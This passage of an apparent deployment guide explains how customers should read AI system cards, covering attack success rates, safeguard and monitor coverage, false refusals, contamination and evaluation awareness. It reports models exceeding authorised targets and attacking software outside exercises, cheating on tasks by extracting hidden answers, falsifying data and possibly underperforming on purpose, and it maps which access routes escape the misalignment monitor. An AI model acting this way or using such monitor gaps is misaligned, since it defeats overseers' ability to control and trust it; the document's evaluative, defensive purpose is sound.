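| Same chance everywhere, 0.6% per attempt | 0.6% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 45% |
| 12% per attempt in a tenth of scenarios, zero in the rest | 1.2% | 7.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Certain failure in 8.5% of scenarios, zero in the rest | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The three rows agree at 15 attempts, so the headline number doesn't show which is closest to the truth. OpenAI also charts the rates for one and ten attempts, which a reader can compare with the table. A one-attempt rate near 8.5%, for example, would rule out the top row. But the chart stops at 15 attempts, and a scenario that survived all of them might still fail on the fortieth.

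The competition offers some evidence about the pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. About 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, or roughly 60. If these successes had been spread at random across the 37 scenarios, they would have reached about 30 scenarios, but they reached 13. This suggests that some scenarios were much weaker than others, although part of the unevenness may reflect where the competitors concentrated. Luck also mattered, since many successful attacks did not work again when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. Both findings suggest a pattern between those in the top and bottom rows, although Astra may differ from Opus 4.5.

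The average matters less to the insurer than whether its claims inbox resembles one of the weak scenarios. If it does, a persistent attacker will probably succeed, and the insurer should limit what the agent can do without approval. Otherwise, the risk could be far below 8.5%. The insurer can ask OpenAI or Gray Swan which kinds of scenario failed, or run similar attacks on its own product.

In the competition, 8.5% of individual attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but this does not show that the model is as secure as Astra. The figure makes no allowance for repeated tries, and the organisers had asked for the vendors' filters to be off. They also counted most attacks as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the concealment requirement. A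 company that would lose the money whether or not the theft was visible should use the 16% figure.

### When a test finds no failures

Recent cards often report results of zero. For example, OpenAI tested dots on 100 simulated inboxes, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks written by an automated attacker. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. The attacks were not fully independent trials, because they came from one attacking system and shared 100 inboxes. If they had been independent, the result would be strong evidence that the true success rate was below about 0.02%. If each inbox should count as one trial instead, the result rules out only a failure rate above about 3% of inboxes.

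Human testers did find weaknesses in dots, so the zero applies only to the automated attacker. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response and is still working on known vulnerabilities, which it says are hard to reproduce and usually require a very permissive user or an elaborate attack. The programmer Simon Willison is similarly cautious about another test, in which attackers tried about 6,000 times to get a secret from an email agent and failed. Willison (2026) accepts that developers have made such attacks much harder, but still advises against any system in which a successful one could do irreversible damage. A claims agent that can send money without approval would be such a system.

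Small tests need even more caution. OpenAI checked whether dots would adapt when someone changed a task or withdrew a permission partway through. The dots passed in 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%), and a standard calculation puts the plausible range for their true pass rate at about 81% to 97%. They passed all 17 episodes in which the permission explicitly changed, but a system that failed one time in seven would still have about a 7% chance of passing 17 in a row.

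OpenAI itself publishes the ranges for its main jailbreak tests. On cybersecurity prompts, GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of attacks (range 83.8% to 90.5%) and the more expensive GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% (75.4% to 83.5%). Luna's lead is probably real for this set of prompts, but it may not be an advantage, since OpenAI notes that Luna has a broader tendency to refuse, which would also affect legitimate requests. The ranges cover only chance differences in which similar prompts were chosen. They do not account for changes to the test, which can matter as much. When OpenAI slightly updated its test of whether a model respects a refusal from an automated reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%.

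### How HealthBench adjusts for length

The scoring rule in a test of open-ended answers can determine which of two models ranks higher. On HealthBench Professional, an answer earns points by meeting criteria in a rubric, so Astra's score of 64.7 does not mean that 64.7% of its answers were correct. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points to answers below that length on the same principle.

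Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over the neutral length. The adjustment deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters over that length, or about 3.5 points in this case, which lowers the score from 68.2 to the published 64.7.

The adjustment makes little difference to the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were almost equally long. It reverses the ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Sol.

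| Model | Average length | Score before adjustment | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 characters | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1,573 characters | 59.5 | 60.8 |

The newer model met fewer of the criteria but scored slightly higher after adjustment for length, because its answers were half as long. A hospital that wants short replies for busy staff may agree with that ranking. If a hospital uses the model to draft detailed advice that a clinician will cut down, it has more reason to look at the unadjusted scores.

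The length correction also has limits. On the general version of HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI links the drop to GPT-6 Sol's answers being about 45% shorter, which puts them outside the range of lengths it used to set the penalty. Neither score is a good guide to how the model would perform if a customer asked it for fuller answers, which is easy to do and test.

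### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games whose rules and goals the player must discover by trial and error. It has little to do with insurance, but it shows unusually clearly how much the test set-up can affect a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

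On the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game with them. On the official set-up, no leading model had solved any level of that game beyond the first.

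Reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it acts, also made much more difference on the standard set-up than on the adapted one. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort. On the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The low-effort run on the standard set-up was also more expensive, costing about $38,000 compared with $26,000 at maximum effort.

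The next model shows a similar gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted set-up. On the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents this as the company's new model for the hardest projects, so a customer who adopts it cannot assume that the older Astra's office results still apply.)

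Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapted one to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score, which came from the adapted set-up. A buyer who compared that with a rival's score from the standard set-up would greatly overestimate Astra's lead.

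A customer that has already chosen the model should look for the test set-up that resembles its own product. For example, if the software firm that builds the insurer's claims agent sends each step as a fresh request and keeps only a short summary, the agent works more like the standard set-up. It may then lose track of long tasks that the same model handles well in ChatGPT. The engineers can check this in an afternoon, and changing the settings may fix the problem.

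### What common statements allow a reader to conclude

| Statement in a card | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| The new model made 82% fewer mistakes than the old one. | It did better on the same tasks in the same set-up. The gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. |
| Error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. | The results can rank models and types of failure. They cannot forecast how often a customer will see a failure. |
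| We tested the model without production safeguards. | The model alone behaves this way. The finished product probably blocks more abuse, and may also interrupt more legitimate work. |
| Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts. | This is the average chance for an attacker who stops at 15. One who continues may do no better or much better. |
| We observed no successful attacks. | These attackers failed. The true rate has an upper limit that depends on how many independent trials there were. |
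| The difference is not statistically significant. | The test could not separate the models. There may still be a real difference that a larger test would find. |
| This test is saturated. | Recent models score too close to the top for the test to tell them apart. The problem it measures may still occur in practice. |
| The score is adjusted for length. | The ranking includes a judgement about how long an answer should be. Customers who want longer or shorter answers should also check the unadjusted score. |
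| The model set a record on a benchmark. | It had the best score under the stated conditions. A comparison is fair only if its rivals had similar tools, memory and effort. |
| The model passed every case in this category. | The category is a lower priority for new controls if there were many cases. With 17 cases, it is too early to remove any. |

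## Which safeguards reach the customer's own product?

A published test result may describe the bare model or the model with its production safeguards, but a customer's product may have only some of those safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic protect their newest models with trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of agents, action against accounts, and special access for vetted users. The refusals come with the model wherever it runs. The other safeguards depend on the access route, which an engineer may have chosen years ago for reasons unrelated to safety. The access route is the product or programming interface through which the customer reaches the model.

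### Refusals and filters

The developer trains the model to refuse some requests. A customer can test which requests the model refuses and add instructions that make it more cautious, but cannot directly inspect the boundary it was trained to follow. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter boundary, which rules out many dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications), and applies it to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI controls which boundary applies, so a customer may notice only that the model refuses more often.

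Filters run on the developer's servers. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies the type of risk in the reply and blocks the most dangerous replies. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also tracks patterns inside the model as it writes. If a pattern is suspicious, the system pauses the reply and runs another check to determine whether to continue or stop it.

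The customer sees a delay or a missing answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. OpenAI also warned that, for the GPT-5.6 models, many risky requests in a short period could lead to temporary checks on everything an account sends, and that activity in Codex could slow down ChatGPT.

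These filters cover only a few subjects, so a company worried about libel, discrimination or bad financial advice has to add its own. They also miss some of the activity they are meant to block. When OpenAI compared its always-on agents, dots, with Codex, the safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

The access route changes how Anthropic's filters affect users. A customer that builds on the programming interface must itself arrange the fallback from Claude Fable 5 to an older model. Anthropic offered a setting, in beta at launch, that retries a refused request on another model, and it does not charge for a request that Fable refuses before producing any output. If the software firm behind the insurer's product neither uses the setting nor builds its own retry, policyholders will get refusals where they could have had answers. If it uses the setting,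 some answers will come from a model that the insurer may never have tested.

### Protections that belong to the developer's own products

Some safeguards are part of ChatGPT or Codex, and a customer who builds a separate product on the same model should not expect to get them. In Codex, for example, a second model reviews certain commands before they run outside a restricted workspace, and can block them. In all its own products, OpenAI also gives the model standard instructions to discourage it from misreporting its work. OpenAI left those instructions out of its deception tests, so the test conditions may resemble a firm's own agent more closely than ChatGPT does.

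The same applies to young users. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, but the break reminders for teenagers and the parental controls are features of ChatGPT. A school that builds its own homework assistant would have to give the model its users' ages and create any parental controls itself. Likewise, a firm that builds a payments agent needs its own version of OpenAI's confirmation policy.

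### Monitoring of agents

OpenAI's misalignment monitor looks for agents that act outside their user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. It examines Astra's chain of thought as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes how coverage depends on the type of request.

| Route to Astra | Monitored? | Can the customer receive alerts? | Can the monitor stop the agent? |
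|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes, in eligible business workspaces | Yes, and the user can sometimes resume |
| Responses API, with a feature that links requests together | Yes | Yes, after setting them up | Yes, but the conversation cannot resume |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | Yes, after setting them up | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

The features that link requests are persisted reasoning, WebSockets (a connection that stays open) and OpenAI's own method of compressing long conversations. Without them, requests are stateless, meaning that no lasting identifier connects each one to the one before. The monitor can then flag a suspicious request but cannot recognise the next step of the same job and block it. The system does not cover the Chat Completions API, because that API does not let Astra reason and use tools at the same time, although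 OpenAI's other safety checks still apply there.

OpenAI's help page, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, lists only linked requests as monitored on the Responses API. A customer that relies on alerts for stateless requests should therefore ask OpenAI to confirm that it will receive those alerts. The page also describes the monitoring system as being for Astra models. A customer that moves to GPT-6 Sol or Luna, which have older safeguards, should ask whether the monitoring still applies.

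Even on a fully covered route, the monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so it may act too late. Suppose the insurer's agent is paying 400 approved claims and the monitor stops it at the 212th. That payment may already have gone out, and stopping the agent does not reverse it. The job also cannot be resumed through the API, so if the software firm kept no record of completed payments, running the batch again would pay up to 212 policyholders twice.

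OpenAI tells developers not to retry a stopped job automatically. It says they should send no further actions, keep the relevant records, and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. OpenAI also recommends human approval for consequential actions. For payments, approval is the stronger control because it happens before the money is sent. Because a flag may be a false alarm, it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a fault.

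### What an alert contains

Business customers can have OpenAI's alerts sent to their own security systems through a webhook, an automatic message to a web address they run. The message contains only an alert number, which the customer's software uses to fetch a short record. In a sample published by OpenAI, the record includes the model, the time, the affected request and a category, which is possible unintended access to data. It also shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but a registered block does not confirm that the agent stopped.

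The record contains no transcript, so the customer needs its own logs to find out what happened. Customers with zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their conversations, do not get the short reason either. In ChatGPT, they may also lose the option to review the findings and resume.

Someone also has to switch the alerts on. OpenAI requires companies to set them up separately for each API project and for their ChatGPT and Codex workspace, where only a workspace owner can configure them. An insurer with alerts in its staff's ChatGPT workspace would not receive alerts about its claims product, because the API project for that product belongs to the software firm. The insurer's contract should require the firm to pass on alerts within a fixed time.

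### Action against accounts

Developers also watch for patterns of misuse across an account. OpenAI may respond by adding monitoring, blocking more requests, withdrawing advanced abilities, or suspending the account. The customer has little control over these measures but can limit the damage from one bad user.

A safety identifier is a code that the customer attaches to each request to show which end user sent it. OpenAI recommends scrambling a username or email address so that the code does not reveal who the person is. The identifier is optional, but under OpenAI's guidance on suspicious cybersecurity activity, a customer that omits it may temporarily lose access for its whole organisation. If the customer supplies identifiers, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

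If a software firm serves 30 insurers from one account without identifiers, a single policyholder experimenting with attack code could interrupt claims handling at all 30.

Customers that use identifiers also take on duties. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for GPT-5, says that OpenAI could not unblock an individual identifier once it had blocked it. The customer also had to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and the whole organisation could still lose access after repeated violations. A laboratory that gives each scientist an identifier should therefore find out how to appeal before a false alarm locks someone out.

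### Access for vetted users

OpenAI runs two programmes for organisations that need fewer restrictions, one for cybersecurity and one for biology. Applicants for the biology programme must show who they are and what they intend to do. In the cybersecurity programme, each member must also turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue, and members who leave it off get standard access.

Vetting expands what the model will do within a defined field. On tests of authorised attacks against a customer's own systems, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks with standard access and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted customers. On a separate test of more advanced requests, many of them outside the programme's scope, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. Monitoring continues under the programme, and the most dangerous requests remain off limits.

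Anthropic's arrangement leaves more to the customer because Claude Mythos 5 launched without Fable 5's classifiers. An organisation with access therefore has more reason to control which of its staff can use the model. Under either arrangement, access should go to the team that needs it. The insurer's security staff might have good grounds to apply, but the insurer has no such grounds for its claims chatbot.

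### What false blocks cost a laboratory and a retailer

In SecureBio's test of biology requests, false blocks rose from 1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.7% with Astra, while the share of unwanted requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%.

For a laboratory that sends 2,000 harmless biology requests a month, these rates would mean 94 false blocks with Astra and 20 with Sol. Longer jobs suffer more. If an agent makes 20 such requests in the course of one task, and each has the same independent chance of a block, the chance of at least one is

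1 − 0.953²⁰ ≈ 62%

for Astra, and about 18% for Sol. Real blocks probably cluster by subject, which would spare some projects and halt others repeatedly. A group that studies crop yields may rarely notice the safeguards, whereas one that studies respiratory viruses could run into them every day, since troubleshooting experiments on such viruses is one of the activities that OpenAI restricts.

Some of these failures are hard to spot. SecureBio counted "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without really answering. A scientist might mistake one for a poor answer and waste an hour rephrasing the question.

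A block is also weak evidence of misconduct by the person who triggered it. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the laboratory's requests is of the kind SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. Out of 10,000 requests, Astra would correctly refuse about 8 and wrongly refuse about 470. Fewer than 2% of the refusals would be correct, so a manager who treated each block as a sign of misconduct would nearly always be wrong.

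A cheaper model won't necessarily refuse fewer benign requests. In OpenAI's biology test, which measures the model without the full set of production safeguards, Astra refused 2.2% of benign requests, GPT-6 Sol 3.6% and GPT-6 Luna 4.2%.

Wrongful refusals matter much less to a retailer. If its shopping assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, perhaps 200 will touch on biology or chemistry, such as those about weedkiller or food supplements. At SecureBio's rates, Astra would wrongly refuse about nine of these and Sol about two. The retailer could show those customers a polite message and a telephone number, so it has no reason to choose a model based on these refusal rates.

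The launch figure for Claude Fable 5, fallback in under 5% of sessions on average, conceals the same contrast. Imagine that biologists and security staff account for 4% of all sessions and trigger the classifiers every time, while everyone else does so in 0.5% of sessions. The average is then

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 0.5% ≈ 4.5%,

which fits the published figure. A retailer with 100,000 sessions would see about 500 with a fallback, and a laboratory would see one in every session. The laboratory's side of this example is not far-fetched, because at launch Anthropic diverted most requests related to biology and chemistry. It has since changed the filters, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page mentions a substantial reduction in false positives for Fable 5's biology safeguards.

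A fallback is less disruptive than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer. Nobody would notice the change of model in an answer about shoe sizes, but a change halfway through a week-long research task could spoil the result. A per-session fallback rate does not measure how much of each session the older model handled.

### Who keeps the logs

A filter can check a single request without storing it, but detecting a stolen password or an attack divided among several accounts requires a record of earlier requests. Anthropic therefore required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through cloud hosts, to be kept for 30 days. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time a person looked at it.

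Many regulated companies could not accept this. A law firm may not be allowed to store privileged documents with another supplier, and a bank may have to notify its clients when it adds one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that a group representing large US financial institutions wanted to know who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could access, and when a human could look at the data. Any buyer could ask any developer the same questions.

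Anthropic responded in September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the activity logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

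The customer chooses separately whether to use its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. A bank that wants no Anthropic employee to read its data should check that it has selected all the options it needs. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

This solves much of the privacy problem by giving the customer more work. If a flag about a stolen password arrives on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the thief can use the password all weekend. The system also checks only for serious misuse, so it does not replace reviewing the quality of answers.

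The service is not yet available to every customer. It entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, and Anthropic warns on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page that applying does not guarantee access. While they waited for the service, eligible customers received zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which by Anthropic's own reasoning meant weaker detection. In September, Anthropic was still working on support for other companies' products built on Claude, so an insurer that uses Claude through a software firm should ask whether the service is available for that product.

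### Cloud hosts, fine-tuning and open-weight models

A customer who uses a model through a cloud host also has to establish the host's role in the safeguards. OpenAI also offers Astra through Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, but it describes the coverage of its misalignment monitor only for ChatGPT, Codex and its own interfaces. A customer on Azure or Bedrock should get written answers on which filters run, who receives alerts, who can suspend the account and how long anyone keeps the logs. Anthropic, by contrast, promises equivalent Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on the three largest clouds.

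Some customers also use a gateway, a service that passes requests to several developers. The gateway needs to pass on the safety identifiers too, or the developer will again see all the customer's users as one user. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how its gateway does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the customer's own examples, changes the model the developer tested. OpenAI cautions that this could bring out behaviour the company did not see in its evaluations, so a customer can no longer rely on the published refusal rates. Filters that track a model's internal patterns may also need retuning, because OpenAI has to tune them separately for each model. A customer should ask whether the developer has retuned them for the fine-tuned version, and should repeat its own refusal tests whatever the answer.

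When a customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the only safeguard included is the model's trained refusals, and the customer has to supply the other layers. For filtering, it could install gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the user writes. OpenAI compares its own second-stage filter to this model. Monitoring takes more effort, since someone has to decide what counts as suspicious, keep the records and be available to stop an agent. In return, the customer keeps all its data and can tailor the filters to its work. This arrangement may suit a laboratory with a security team, but probably not a small retailer.

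### Who is responsible for what

In the table, the product builder is the company that connects the model to tools and data, like the software firm in the insurance example. An organisation that builds its own product has the duties in both middle columns. If a cloud host is involved, the contract should state which of the developer's tasks the host performs.

| Layer | Developer | Product builder | Organisation using the product | With an open-weight model |
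|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Trains and tests them | Tests them on the product's subjects, and again after fine-tuning | Reports harmless requests that fail | They come with the model, and the builder tests them |
| Filters | Runs them for a few high-risk subjects | Handles refusals, delays and fallbacks, and adds filters for other subjects | Decides which other subjects matter | The builder supplies all of them |
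| Monitoring of agents | Runs it on certain access routes | Chooses a covered route, forwards alerts and records every action | Names someone to review stopped work | The builder creates it |
| Action against accounts | Restricts or bans | Sends an identifier for each end user and keeps blocked users out | Deals with users who were wrongly blocked | The builder and the organisation detect and remove abusers |
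| Vetted access | Checks applicants and sets limits | Applies if the product needs it | Shows a legitimate need and limits which staff have access | The organisation decides who may use the model |
| Logs | Keeps or deletes them under the contract | Sets up storage and keys | Sets the retention period and ensures that someone reads the flags | The organisation stores and reviews everything |
| Permissions and approvals | Gives advice, and builds controls into its own products | Builds limits and approval steps | Decides which actions need a person's approval | Same as for other models |
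| Correct answers | Publishes general test results | Tests the finished product | Sets the acceptable error rate and checks real cases | Same as for other models |

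## How complete and reliable are the documents?

Customers can divide up the work in this way only if the developer's documents describe the model fully and correctly. Some documents leave out information customers need. Some emphasise a flattering result and leave a worse one in the details. Others contain measurements that mislead even though the developer reported them honestly, because the model had seen the answers in training or recognised that it was being tested. Fuller disclosure would fix the first two problems but not the third.

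### Missing information

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score AI companies' openness on 100 indicators, such as whether a company publishes basic facts about its model. In the latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest since the index began in 2023, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

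The average score was 17 points lower than in 2024, although still 4 points higher than in 2023. Stricter marking explains part of the fall, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to meet. Companies also cooperated less, and only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and may have missed some disclosures even though an AI agent helped them search.

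*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Google, Amazon and three other companies no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. A deploying organisation can usually manage without those facts. It has more reason to worry about xAI and Midjourney, which disclosed nothing about their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of the index. The paper suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to be highly open.

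The index measures disclosure, and it predates Astra and Fable. An insurer can treat a low score as a warning that it will have to ask more questions before buying, but it cannot conclude from IBM's score that IBM's models make fewer mistakes in handling claims.

Documentation for open-weight models is more uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, but only 75.2% had fields about safety and 21.2% had a usage policy. The 75.2% figure may overstate how much safety information is available, because many safety sections contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing what the developer tested or how the model failed. The number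 of downloads had almost no relationship to the depth of the documentation.

Many of these models were also trained partly on the output of other models, and their cards rarely identify which ones. A hospital that installs such a model cannot tell where its refusal behaviour came from or whether it inherited a known fault. The hospital could also break a usage policy it has never seen. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the Qwen cards do not mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy is enforceable when the licence grants broad rights, so the hospital's lawyers should read both the policy and the licence.

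Sometimes a system card covers a slightly different product from the one on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on an AI safety forum, Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained that Pro was probably the world's best model for several dangerous tasks and that they could find no safety tests of it. They had noticed the same gap for GPT-5.2 Pro after it scored surprisingly high on a biology benchmark they ran.

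The authors later added a correction. They wrote that a Pro version is probably the same model, given more computing power to work on a problem several times in parallel, and that OpenAI had released Pro versions without their own cards since at least o3-pro. They still recommended that outsiders test new releases quickly, arguing that the combined system can do more than the model alone and that OpenAI itself sells it as a separate model.

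OpenAI came closest to an answer when it released its next model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk. The *GPT-5 System Card* used the same reasoning, and OpenAI ran biology tests on that Pro version because the model was near the High threshold.

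This largely answers the charge that OpenAI released an unexamined model, but it leaves unclear whether OpenAI ran any separate tests on GPT-5.4 Pro. The ordinary model's results are also a better proxy for Pro in some areas than in others. Trained refusals probably carry over to Pro, whereas capability scores will probably rise with more computing power. A customer who cannot find the exact product in a card should ask the developer which results still apply.

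### Selective information

Launch announcements are more selective than system cards. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the alignment tests in its card compare Astra only with other OpenAI models. The results support the claim that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the tests, but they cannot show that it behaves better than Claude.

In the announcement, OpenAI supports the claim with a test in which it gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In the card, OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. The card also includes the UK AI Security Institute's result from a different simulation, in which Astra attacked software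 outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs.

OpenAI published that result without a figure for an earlier model. AISI supplied the comparison on 28 September, when it reported that Astra made such unsanctioned attacks more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models had. Astra therefore did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's planted target but worse on AISI's simulated supply chain. Both results can be correct because the tasks differ, but the announcement included only the favourable one.

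Capability scores also need careful reading. OpenAI advertised the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. It reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. A buyer who wants the model for office work has good reason to ask for the GDPval score, although the omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly.

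A reviewer can find such omissions by comparing successive cards. The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 had a section on bias and estimated how often the model would break OpenAI's content rules in ordinary ChatGPT use. For harassment, the estimate was about 0.056% of the model's replies before other safeguards. The Astra card, published less than five months later, has neither a bias section nor such estimates for ChatGPT. OpenAI had called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased, which may be why it left them out. A bank that relied on the bias section for its last approval now has to ask for an update or run its own tests.

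### When the model has seen the answers

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI believes that contamination may have inflated the score, because Astra had probably read about old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. The opening paragraph of the launch announcement gives the 100% score without this caveat.

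OpenAI checked the result with a new version of the test that used only flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. The perfect score is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that Astra is much better than Sol at this work is sound. A customer should look for this kind of follow-up whenever a model does very well on an old public test.

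Answers can also leak from the test itself. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. OpenAI retired the test after finding that some interim versions of the model had worked out that there was only one, from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, also had trouble measuring how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, because the model often cheated. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. Its result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts, so no single figure would have been reliable. The problem extends beyond this model. In November, Kinniment,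 Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

For an insurer, contamination is most likely in professional exams. If the questions for a broker's licence have been online for years, a model may pass because they were in its training data. A test based on the insurer's unpublished claims files would be fairer.

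### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested. The results are misleading if the model then behaves differently from how it would in real use. It might be more careful because it predicts that its work will be checked, or more reckless because it treats the situation as unreal.

When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, the notes of Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, close to the 53% difference across all tasks. This is fairly good evidence that the awareness Astra wrote down did not cause the improvement. However, the check cannot detect awareness that a model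 leaves out of its notes, and Astra's notes are shorter and less complete than Sol's.

In staged tests, Astra more often showed signs of awareness that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its work, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

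The uncertainty can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacked outside software in AISI's simulation only when it had correctly worked out that its surroundings were fake, those 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI was not much reassured by this possibility, because other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that those systems were simulated.

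OpenAI advises readers to treat a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about its grading or monitoring. It also doubts that it could reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming in a test. For a customer, the replay of ordinary work is therefore better evidence than a test designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, since the model has fewer reasons to suspect a test, and records from the customer's own product are better still.

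### What outside testers can confirm

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a favourable result, but the developer usually decides what the tester can see and for how long.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows the benefits and drawbacks of such access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, which ordinary customers do not receive. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published summary. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the page and still reported the record rate of cheating. The approval requirement evidently did not prevent criticism, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI had anything removed.

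The testers of Astra had varying access, and most of them set clear limits on what they would conclude.

| Tester | Access and conditions | Limits on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
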